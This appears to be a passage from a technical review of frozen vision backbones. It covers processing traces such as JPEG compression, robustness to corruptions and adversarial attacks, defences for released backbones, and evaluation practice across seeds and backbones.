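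### Traces of cameras and compression

Some effects of image processing are invisible to people but easy to detect in the features. Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and trained a linear head to identify the setting from frozen features. With some backbones trained on images and captions, as CLIP was, the head was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Backbones trained without labels or captions generally carried the weakest traces of the compression.

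The features also contain information about cameras. Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, then used a linear head to predict which of nine makers produced the camera. With several of the caption-trained backbones, accuracy exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

To see whether this affects recognition, they photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo from a pair, the system had to find the other by comparing features. A backbone that was almost perfect when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera could fall below 85% when the wrong answers came from the same type as the query.

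In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the pretraining data. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. Each training image got its class's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for each of several values of p.

Their measure of distraction uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image by the training images with the most similar features. In one condition, training images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image and all other classes have a different one. The other condition reverses this. The measure is

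distraction = |A_pos-same − A_neg-same|

where the two terms are the accuracies in these conditions. Features unaffected by compression would give zero.

Distraction grew as p increased. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the correlation was weak but fell when it was strong. Accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same class-dependent way as the training images. The networks also became better at predicting resizing and camera maker, although only compression had been tied to class. They seem to have learned to use fine pixel-level detail in general.

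Real datasets have much weaker correlations of this kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG setting is 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k consistently showed more distraction than those pretrained on ImageNet, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. In captioned web photographs, the association between camera settings and subject is stronger, at 0.255. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Training on a subset with a stronger association increased distraction, while training on one with a weaker association tended to reduce it.

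Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. One adds colour changes, greyscale and blur during pretraining. The other freezes the backbone and alternates between training a linear layer on its output and training a classifier to identify the JPEG setting. The layer is trained to make that classifier fail while keeping the features close to the originals. The table below gives the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier, and its other columns give distraction in percentage points.

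| Remedy | Accuracy | JPEG | Resizing | Camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Linear layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The linear layer suits cached features because it can transform stored vectors, but training it requires features from images recompressed in several ways. A linear head placed after the layer is equivalent to a linear head on the original features, so the layer can only change which head the fitting procedure selects.

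Extra augmentation also raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. Less reliance on processing traces may have contributed to these gains, but training on greyscale pictures could itself help with sketches. The linear layer often helped the most sensitive backbones on shifted images and sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

### How traces can distort a benchmark

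Suppose a benchmark's moth pictures come from a club that saves its files at high quality, and its butterfly pictures from a website that compresses them more. If the test pictures come from the same two sources, a head can use compression to tell them apart, which makes the task look easier than it is.

Suppose the out-of-distribution test set comes from a phone app that compresses every picture equally. Compression no longer helps identify the species, so accuracy falls. A researcher might attribute the whole drop to new backgrounds or lighting. If the new source instead compressed moths more than butterflies, compression would point to the wrong species, and the benchmark would look harder than it would if compression were unrelated to species.

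When Ramos and colleagues processed all the training images one way and the test images another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with identical processing. But the effects were large when processing depended on class. Researchers can accidentally link processing to class, for example by saving edited pictures of one class with a different script from the untouched pictures of another.

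Image processing can also affect measured distances between datasets. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that JPEG compression produced large Fréchet Inception Distances between pictures that look alike. Yu and colleagues used the same metric to measure how far each visual style was from ImageNet, so some of the distance they measured could reflect file formats.

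In the ResNet-50 that Stojnić and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about compression increased up to the third of five blocks and then declined. Moving a head to an earlier layer can improve accuracy on shifted images, but it may also make traces of compression easier for the head to use.

Recompressing every image in the same way and caching the features again is a useful check. If the scores change a lot, compression was probably affecting them. If they don't, traces of earlier processing may remain in the pixels, because recompression doesn't erase them all.

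### Common corruptions through a frozen backbone

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far blur, noise and other changes to an image move its features in a frozen backbone. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 and found the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of an image and its altered versions. The radius is 0 if the features didn't move, and it is at most 1.

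Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was more stable overall. For vision transformers of the same size, JPEG compression gave a larger average radius with CLIP (0.084) than with DINOv2 (0.038), but defocus blur gave a smaller one with CLIP (0.108) than with DINOv2 (0.146). The JPEG compression was much stronger than in the experiments on invisible traces, with quality settings of 30 to 70 instead of 75 to 95.

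The next table shows accuracy on clean images, followed by the change in percentage points. The CLIP system matches images to class names. The DINOv2 system uses a larger backbone and a linear probe.

| Perturbation | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
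| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

The DINOv2 system lost less accuracy in every row, but its backbone and head both differ from CLIP's, so either could explain the difference. Accuracy loss correlated closely with the radius across all nine perturbations tested (0.89 to 0.94).

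Stable features are not necessarily good, however. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to give similar vectors for original and compressed pictures. When they also penalised changes to the original features, the radius was 0.06 and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 68.0%. Without that penalty, the radius was only 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, presumably because the backbone gave almost every picture the same vector.

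Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, studied whether a new head on a frozen backbone can cope with corrupted chest X-rays. They fitted small heads to clean features from four backbones, three pretrained on medical images and one, I-JEPA, on ordinary photographs. They then trained the heads further on clean images and corrupted copies. The scores are AUROC averaged over 14 diseases, where guessing gives 0.5. Each cell gives the score before this further training, then the score after it.

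| Test images | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Brightness × 2.2 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Contrast × 2.5 | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.67 |

On clean images, the original heads scored 0.58, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.65. Noise therefore lowered I-JEPA's score by 0.11, and the average similarity between its clean and noisy features was 0.33, where 1 means no change in direction. Yet the retrained head scored 0.68 on noisy images, so the features still contained useful information that the clean-trained head did not use.

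Robustness accounts for only part of the improvement. The retrained I-JEPA head did better on noisy images than the original head had done on clean ones. A fresh linear classifier on clean I-JEPA features scored 0.75, which suggests that the original head was poorly fitted and would have improved with further training even without corrupted copies. The before and after scores may also come from test subsets of different sizes. The corrupted training copies had the same kinds and strength of damage as the test images, so the results don't show how the heads would perform on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

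Brightness was the hardest damage to repair, and RadJEPA's score didn't improve at all. Multiplying pixel values by 2.2 can turn light grey areas pure white, which would remove detail before the backbone receives the image. Mansur and colleagues call darkening the X-rays to 30% of their brightness the mildest setting, although it is a severe change. It moved the features of CheXWorld and X-WIN further than brightening did but lowered AUROC less, so how far the features move is not always a good guide to how much a classifier's performance will drop.

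## Whether robustness shown on features survives attacks on the image

A researcher can test a head against attack by altering the stored feature vectors. A real attacker usually alters the image instead, and the backbone determines how far the vector moves as a result. A head that withstands every change to its vectors up to a certain size may therefore still fail after a slight change to the pixels.

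### From a feature-space margin to a claim about images

Take a two-class head that computes the score s(x) = w · g(x) + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. When a pixel change δ moves the features from g(x) to g(x + δ), the offset b cancels:

s(x + δ) − s(x) = w · (g(x + δ) − g(x))

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

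|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

The prediction can flip only if the score changes by at least its distance from zero, the margin m. A feature shift shorter than m/‖w‖ therefore cannot flip the prediction. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the weight vectors of the predicted class and each other class.

Suppose, for example, that the margin is 2 and the weight norm is 0.5. The head then tolerates any shift in the stored features shorter than 2/0.5 = 4. But if a small pixel change can move the features by 9, the score can change by up to 4.5, more than twice the margin, so the radius of 4 doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same. A head with a radius of 6 would be 50% more robust on the stored features but would still have no guarantee against this pixel change.

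A shift of 9 flips the prediction only if it moves the features more than 4 units straight towards the boundary, and it may instead point in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output. A feature-space test can also underestimate robustness, since there may be no image close to the original whose features lie 4 units away in the worst direction.

A feature-space radius guarantees robustness on images only when combined with a bound on how far pixel changes can move the backbone's features. If no pixel change of size ε or less can move the features by more than R, no such change can alter the prediction when R < m/‖w‖. If the features never move by more than L times the size of the pixel change, the feature radius of 4 becomes an image radius of 4/L. R and L are hard to find. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream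 Tasks*, note that computing such a constant is intractable for general neural networks and that methods with guarantees have struggled to scale to ImageNet. Attacks give only a lower bound on R, because a stronger attack might move the features further.

### Measuring the sensitivity of a backbone

Nern and colleagues define a backbone's adversarial sensitivity score as the average, over n images, of the largest feature shift that an allowed pixel change can cause:

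(1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(x_i + δ) − g(x_i)‖

The score needs no labels, so a researcher can estimate it before choosing a task or fitting a head. Their first theorem says that an attack can raise the average loss on these images by at most C · L(W) times the score. C measures how fast the loss can change with the head's outputs, and L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. (For new images from the same source, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as n grows.) Their second theorem is the margin condition for many classes. A prediction y is safe if the feature shift is no larger than the smallest value of

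|s_y − s_j| / ‖w_y − w_j‖

over all other classes j.

They tested both theorems with linear heads on two adversarially trained backbones. Adversarial training uses images altered by an attack, so that the network learns to classify them correctly too. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of scenery and streets. The last column gives the share of images that met the margin condition.

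| Backbone trained on | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
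| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, but so did many that did not meet it. With the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10, only about a third of the images that withstood the attack met the condition. Meeting the condition in these experiments also does not strictly guarantee robustness, because the researchers could only estimate the largest shift with an attack.

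The bound on the rise in loss held in all six cases, but it was 12 to 55 times the actual rise. In the first row, the bound was about 8.6 and the actual rise was 0.74.

A large rise in the score is a useful warning. The ImageNet backbone scored 1.27 on ImageNet, and its robustness collapsed on the two tasks where its score rose most. Nern and colleagues attribute the rise to distribution shift, since CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are tiny and become blurry when enlarged for this backbone. Smaller differences in the score are a poor guide to robustness. The CIFAR-100 backbone was twice as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet its head was more accurate under attack on Fashion-MNIST. Scores from different backbones are not comparable, because their features can differ in scale.

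A stronger weight penalty reduced the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46 in the first row, but this may partly reflect less confident scores, with no more predictions surviving the attack. Halving every weight and offset halves both the margin and the weight norm, so the tolerated shift stays the same, even though the first theorem seems to imply that small weights help.

The score also did not predict what happened after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 backbone raised clean accuracy to 94.2% but cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a head on the frozen ImageNet backbone failed completely under attack, while probing first and then fine-tuning reached 73.9%. Freezing thus kept more robustness than fine-tuning when the features were already stable on the new images, but less when they were not.

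### Attacks on features that harm several tasks

Most released backbones were not adversarially trained. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested images altered to disturb the backbone's features, without using the head or the task. The typical change to a pixel was about 1% of the brightness range, and the largest was about 3%. All the results in the table are for the smallest DINOv2 backbone.

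| Task | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 96.3% | 0.1% |
| Segmentation (overlap with the correct regions) | 81.4% | 11.6% |
| Finding pictures of the same building (average precision) | 82.1% | 0.6% |

By contrast, classification accuracy was 40.6% on images altered specifically to disrupt segmentation. Ordinary corruptions such as heavy compression barely reduced the same classifier's accuracy, so robustness to them is not evidence of robustness to attack. Other backbones were also vulnerable to attack. For example, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.

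Many frozen-feature systems use the same few public backbones, which an attacker can download. Pulfer and colleagues also altered images using the public DINOv2 and used them to test systems built on it. Accuracy was 0.2% with the frozen backbone, 10.4% after LoRA fine-tuning and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. These results show that a frozen backbone lacks the protection that comes from differing from the public version. They do not show that fine-tuning makes a network robust, because the attacker had only the original weights.

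Pulfer and colleagues found that the altered images rarely fooled unrelated backbones, and that resizing or flipping the images weakened the effect. Resizing and flipping now seem less reassuring as defenses. In *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), flipping the image raised a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy from 0% to 31% under a basic attack, but only to 1.2% under one designed to survive such processing.

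### What an adversarially trained backbone passes on

If the backbone's features are stable, a head fitted only on clean images can inherit some of that stability. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained backbones, freezing each one and fitting a new last layer on clean images of the new task. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. The attack was weaker in the two ImageNet rows, with a limit of 5 instead of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

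| Backbone trained on | New task | Ordinary backbone | Adversarially trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.1% / 0.0% | 72.1% / 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.7% / 0.0% | 41.6% / 11.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 22.7% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.8% / 0.1% | 68.9% / 15.2% |

The heads on ordinary backbones failed almost completely, so the robustness in the last column must come from the backbone. That robustness is partial, since the transferred system scored 22.7% under the weaker attack, compared with 53.1% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points with ImageNet backbones and by 8 to 11 points with the smaller CIFAR ones.

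With few training images per class, the frozen robust backbone with a head trained on clean images had the highest accuracy on clean images and under attack. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning on the new task was more robust but took about three times as much computation.

The loss of clean accuracy may be partly unavoidable. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of transformer and simple artificial data, that adversarial pretraining can give the best possible robustness on new tasks learned from clean examples. Ordinary pretraining cannot do this even with unlimited data. However, the adversarially pretrained model can lose clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. These models learn a new task from examples in their input, without a separately fitted head, so the result supports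 the general idea of an unavoidable loss more than any particular figure for image backbones.

### How a clean head can lose the robustness

Shafahi and colleagues also retrained the final layers of robust networks on clean images from the original task. This did not reduce robustness, but robustness fell suddenly as they retrained more of the network. They concluded that robustness lies mainly in the deep features.

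Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, repeated the last-layer test on more networks and found that the new head usually did lose robustness. The first column of the table gives the attack strength, which is the maximum Euclidean length of the change across all pixels and was the same in training and testing.

| Strength | Network and data | Clean accuracy, original → new head | Accuracy under attack, original → new head |
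|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.3% → 88.8% | 68.3% → 67.2% |
| 3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 59.3% → 67.7% | 22.9% → 8.7% |
| 0.5 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73.2% → 73.2% | 63.4% → 62.3% |
| 3 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 62.8% → 64.1% | 38.9% → 34.5% |
| 5 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 56.1% → 58.7% | 27.8% → 22.1% |

Replacing the head leaves the backbone and the data unchanged, so only the head can explain the change in robustness. Carletti and colleagues infer that even a robust backbone produces some combinations of features that are accurate but easy to disturb. Training on attacked images led the original head to mostly avoid these combinations, but training on clean images does not discourage a head from using them.

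A cache of clean features doesn't show which features an attacker can move, so retraining the last layer on it can make the network less robust. The loss of robustness is small for mildly hardened backbones and large for strongly hardened ones, at least on CIFAR-10. A team that refits the head of a robust network should therefore attack the whole system again, even though the backbone has not changed.

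One response is to stabilize the features and widen the margins separately. For speech models, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) first trains the backbone to keep its features stable under attack. It then fits a head on clean recordings and adjusts only that head to widen the margins. Neither step on the head uses attacked recordings from the new task.

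### Stable features and attacks on the head

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) found in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* that stable features may not be enough for robustness to image attacks. They fine-tuned DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on ImageNet so that attacked images kept nearly the same features as clean ones. They then fitted linear heads and tested two attacks, one meant to disturb the features and the other to change the head's output. Both attacks changed the pixels within the same limit.

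| Test data | Backbone | Clean | Attack on the features | Attack on the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardened | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hardened | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | Original | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| STL-10 | Hardened | 97% | 83% | 23% |

Someone who ran only the attack on the features would report that hardening raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 1% to 73%, but the system is almost as weak as before against an attacker who also knows the head. The direction of the shift probably explains the difference. The first attack is designed to move the features as far as possible, which may not change this head's prediction, while the second is designed to move them across the decision boundary, which can be a much shorter distance. Segmentation on the PASCAL VOC images showed the same pattern,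 with hardening raising the overlap score from 0.06 to 0.30 under the first attack but only from 0.00 to 0.02 under the second.

Kowalczuk and colleagues think this result comes from the mismatch between the hardening data and the test data, because the only clear gain against the stronger attack was on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. Their explanation agrees with the high sensitivity that Nern and colleagues measured when they moved an ImageNet backbone to CIFAR-10. The attack's strength may also have contributed. Kowalczuk and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had used 5 for ImageNet backbones because these withstand only smaller changes than CIFAR backbones do.

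### Defences that leave the backbone mostly unchanged

Adversarial training of a large backbone takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to protect released backbones without retraining them. Stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences, so it is important to test a new defence against an attacker who knows about it.

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) adds ten learned vectors to the list of patch vectors that a vision transformer processes. The vectors are trained so that both clean and attacked images produce nearly the features that the original backbone gives for the clean image. The backbone's weights stay fixed, and training takes fewer than 200 steps. With the large DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 62.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.2%. Across all eight DINOv2 versions, clean accuracy fell by an average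 of half a point.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the added vectors. Pulfer and colleagues call the attacks "white-box" because the attacker had the full original backbone, but the attacker designed the images to fool a system without the defence. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could quickly train similar vectors and might then attack more effectively, so the 62.9% holds only while the defence stays secret.

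Belousov and colleagues tested their defence against an informed attacker. They dither each image before it reaches a frozen DINOv2, reducing every colour channel to a few levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. They can also blur the result. The table gives classification accuracy with the small backbone. The uninformed figure is for the strongest of the three uninformed attacks they tried, and the informed figure is the lowest accuracy across ten attack variants that took the dithering into account.

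| Processing | Clean | Uninformed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.4% | |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Four levels | 93.3% | 55.4% | 45.9% |
| Three levels | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Three levels, then blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

The informed attacker lowered the best version's accuracy by only about two points, but the defense itself lowered clean accuracy by four. Blur alone provided most of the protection. Clean performance fell more on other tasks, by about seven points for both segmentation and image retrieval.

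This is better evidence than a test with a secret defence, but the informed attack may have been too weak. It imitated the dithering but not the blur, as Belousov and colleagues describe it. Some variants were clearly poor attacks, since one left even the undefended classifier with 91.6% accuracy. The 77.3% is best treated as an upper estimate until someone attacks the complete pipeline. The pixel changes were also smaller than in most of the other studies, at most 3 on the 0–255 scale.

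Larger backbones benefited more from both defences. With the added vectors, accuracy under attack rose from 31.9% for the small DINOv2 to 63.1% for the giant one. With three-level dithering, retrieval under the uninformed attack rose from 72.0% for the small version to 88.9% for the large one. However, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a different defence on the task of spotting faulty products, and the small DINOv2 did best under attack, by 6 to 13 points. Larger backbones are therefore not reliably easier to protect.

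Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, change more of the system. They adversarially fine-tune two public backbones, train a third on clean task images, and give the most weight to whichever is most confident. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the same data, average accuracy under attack rose from 22.4% to 78.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. The attacker in these main tests knew how the public backbone had been trained but did not target the combined system. (Lei and colleagues also ran tests with a white-box attacker.)

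The "zero sacrifice" in the title depends largely on the third backbone, a network trained on the task's own images. In one test on animal photographs, the undefended system had a clean accuracy of 85.0%. The two hardened backbones alone reached 84.5%, and adding the third raised this to 91.7%.

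## Evaluation protocols that match the test to the claim

Much of the disagreement over frozen features comes from drawing broader claims from experiments than they can support. A team can avoid this by first deciding which of the four kinds of claim it wants to make, then running at least the tests the table lists for that kind. A control head is a standard head fitted on the same features for comparison.

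| Claim | Least evidence it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One way of fitting a head is more robust on these features | Control heads with the same vectors, group labels and tuning budget, refitted on several draws of the training images | Minutes per head |
| The features contain what a robust classifier needs | A head fitted on data in which the spurious cue doesn't predict the label, and the same head on features from an untrained network | One more pass over the images |
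| The whole system will keep working in deployment | New images from the place of use, and pixel changes at several strengths; where attackers matter, an attack that takes the head into account | One pass per altered image, and many per attack |
| A training method makes image models more robust | Control heads on several backbones and datasets, a backbone with less pretraining exposure, and a comparison in which the backbone is trained too | Hours per training run, and far more to pretrain a backbone |

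### A three-point gain on Waterbirds

Suppose a team develops a loss that gives extra weight to badly classified groups. It caches Waterbirds features from one frozen backbone, then trains one head on them with the new loss and another with the ordinary loss. The new loss raises worst-group accuracy from 87% to 90%. (All results in this example are invented.) The worst group is waterbirds on land, which has 642 test images, so three points is 19 images. So far, the team can say only that one head classified 19 more of these images correctly than the other.

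The team trains control heads next, because they take only minutes. The new loss uses group labels and the ordinary loss doesn't, so the team also fits a logistic regression on group-balanced data, as in Deep Feature Reweighting. It tunes every head over the same number of settings and tries raw, standardised and whitened features, since whitening alone can produce a large gain on Waterbirds. If the balanced regression also reaches 90%, the new loss is just another way to balance the groups. If the new loss still leads by three points, the team can claim that it fits a better head on this backbone's features.

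Controls like these can overturn a result. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) compares adapted models of brain recordings with plain linear probes. In a first run with one seed per setting, standardising the features changed the conclusion in six of nine comparisons for one of the two models. With standardised features, adaptation no longer consistently beat the plain probe for either model.

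The team then repeats the comparison on four more backbones, which takes one pass over the images per backbone. The gains on the five backbones are 3.0, 0.4, 5.1, −1.2 and 1.7 points. The loss seems worth trying on another backbone, but it may not help.

All five backbones may have learned about birds in pretraining. To test whether the loss depends on this, the team pretrains two backbones with the same recipe, one on ImageNet and one on a version in which other categories replace the birds. If the loss gains 2.5 points with the first backbone and nothing with the second, the team should say that the loss helps a head use bird features the backbone already has, and should not recommend it for subjects that pretraining didn't cover. Similar gains would suggest that the loss doesn't need those features, although one pair of backbones is weak evidence. Few teams can afford this test. A released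 backbone pretrained without labels is a cheaper substitute, but it differs in more than its exposure to birds.

Next, the team trains the backbone along with the head, with each loss in turn, to complete the two-by-two design. If the gain disappears, the team should present the loss as a method for cached features. If the gain persists across several training runs and on other datasets, the team can reasonably claim that the loss makes image classifiers more robust to spurious backgrounds.

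None of this supports a claim about wildlife-camera pictures. Waterbirds images are composites, so the team would need real photographs from such cameras, including dark and blurred ones. It should also test several strengths of each disturbance. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them at ten noise levels. At the fourth level, ResNet-50s trained in the ordinary way scored 97.4% and those trained with a method called spectral decoupling scored 97.8%. Two levels higher, they scored 54.8% and 76.5%. A test at the fourth level alone would have missed this gap, though its size is uncertain because each figure averages only three networks and the ordinary ones varied widely.

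Training on altered images takes much longer than testing on them. Dolgov's training runs with random augmentation took about 4.4 hours each, whether or not the backbone was frozen.

### Variation over images, heads and backbones

The three-point gain would have been somewhat different on other test birds, and its uncertainty depends on how often the two heads disagree. If only the new head is right on 32 birds and only the old head on 13, a difference of 19, the standard error of the gain is about √(32 + 13)/642, or 1.0 point, and a 95% interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. If the split were 70 to 51, the gain would be the same, but the interval would run from about −0.4 to 6.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

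This calculation treats the test images as independent, which they often aren't. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) compared frozen backbones on 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław. Photographs of one statue often come from the same photographer on the same visit, so Kargın calculated the intervals by resampling whole statues.

Researchers more often repeat the head's training with several random seeds. For a logistic regression with the usual squared penalty, this shows almost no variation, because the problem has one best solution and every seed leads to nearly the same head. Drawing a new sample of training images for each head better shows how much heads vary, but it doesn't test other backbones. The table compares five heads on one backbone with one head on each of the five backbones in the example.

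| Experiment | Gains in points | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One backbone, five heads | 3.1, 2.8, 3.2, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| Five backbones, one head each | 3.0, 0.4, 5.1, −1.2, 1.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 to 4.8 |

The narrow interval is correct for the average gain on that one backbone and test set. It becomes misleading when the team uses it to claim that the loss helps on frozen features in general. Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of σ_B between backbones and σ_H between heads on the same backbone. With B backbones and H heads on each, the standard error of the average gain is

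√(σ_B²/B + σ_H²/(BH))

Fitting more heads reduces only the second term. With σ_B = 2.4 and σ_H = 0.16, roughly the values in the table, the standard error for one backbone is 2.4 points with either five heads or 5,000. With five backbones and one head on each, it is 1.1 points. Even this figure is somewhat optimistic, because released backbones often share architectures and pretraining data and are not a random sample.

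In a chest X-ray study, Mansur and colleagues repeated the further training of their heads with three more seeds. Across these seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.014 AUROC for any backbone, while the averages for the four backbones ranged from 0.579 to 0.671. One seed could still mislead about a single backbone. CheXWorld scored 0.616 with the original seed but averaged 0.579 over the three new ones. Zeng and She found that a third seed reversed a ranking of image backbones that the first two had supported. They recommend either running more seeds or reporting a near-tie and choosing by speed or size.

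Those backbones came from different recipes, but pretraining again with the same recipe can also change the features. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) pretrains small vision transformers three times with each of three methods and fits probes to the frozen features. The standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy across runs was 0.2 points for MAE, 0.6 for the paper's own method and 2.9 for I-JEPA. A three-point difference between two I-JEPA backbones could therefore easily be due to chance.

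These were in-distribution scores, and accuracy on shifted images can vary much more. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a different dataset, 30 times from the same starting weights. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets, in percentage points. The corruptions are at their highest strength.

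| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 trainings | BiT, 30 fine-tunings |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

In the worst cases the spread is about 20 times as large as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of which networks would do well on the corrupted images. Neither set of runs measures variation over pretraining in a frozen-feature experiment, since every ResNet-50 was trained in full and all the BiT networks shared one pretraining run. The figures also describe the accuracy of individual networks, whereas a comparison of two losses depends on the difference in accuracy between them. If both heads use the same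 backbone, some of this variation cancels.

The closest evidence on repeated pretraining with frozen features comes from language models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. The researchers froze each model, trained five heads on it to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly the errors correlated with the share of men and women in each occupation. Accuracy was similar across models, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, and much of that variation came from the pretraining seed.

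Training each model further on text with swapped gendered pronouns lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. The ranges before and after this training overlapped, but comparing each model with its own untreated counterpart showed that most improved. Comparing one untreated model with an unrelated treated one could have shown either an improvement or a decline, depending on which two were chosen.

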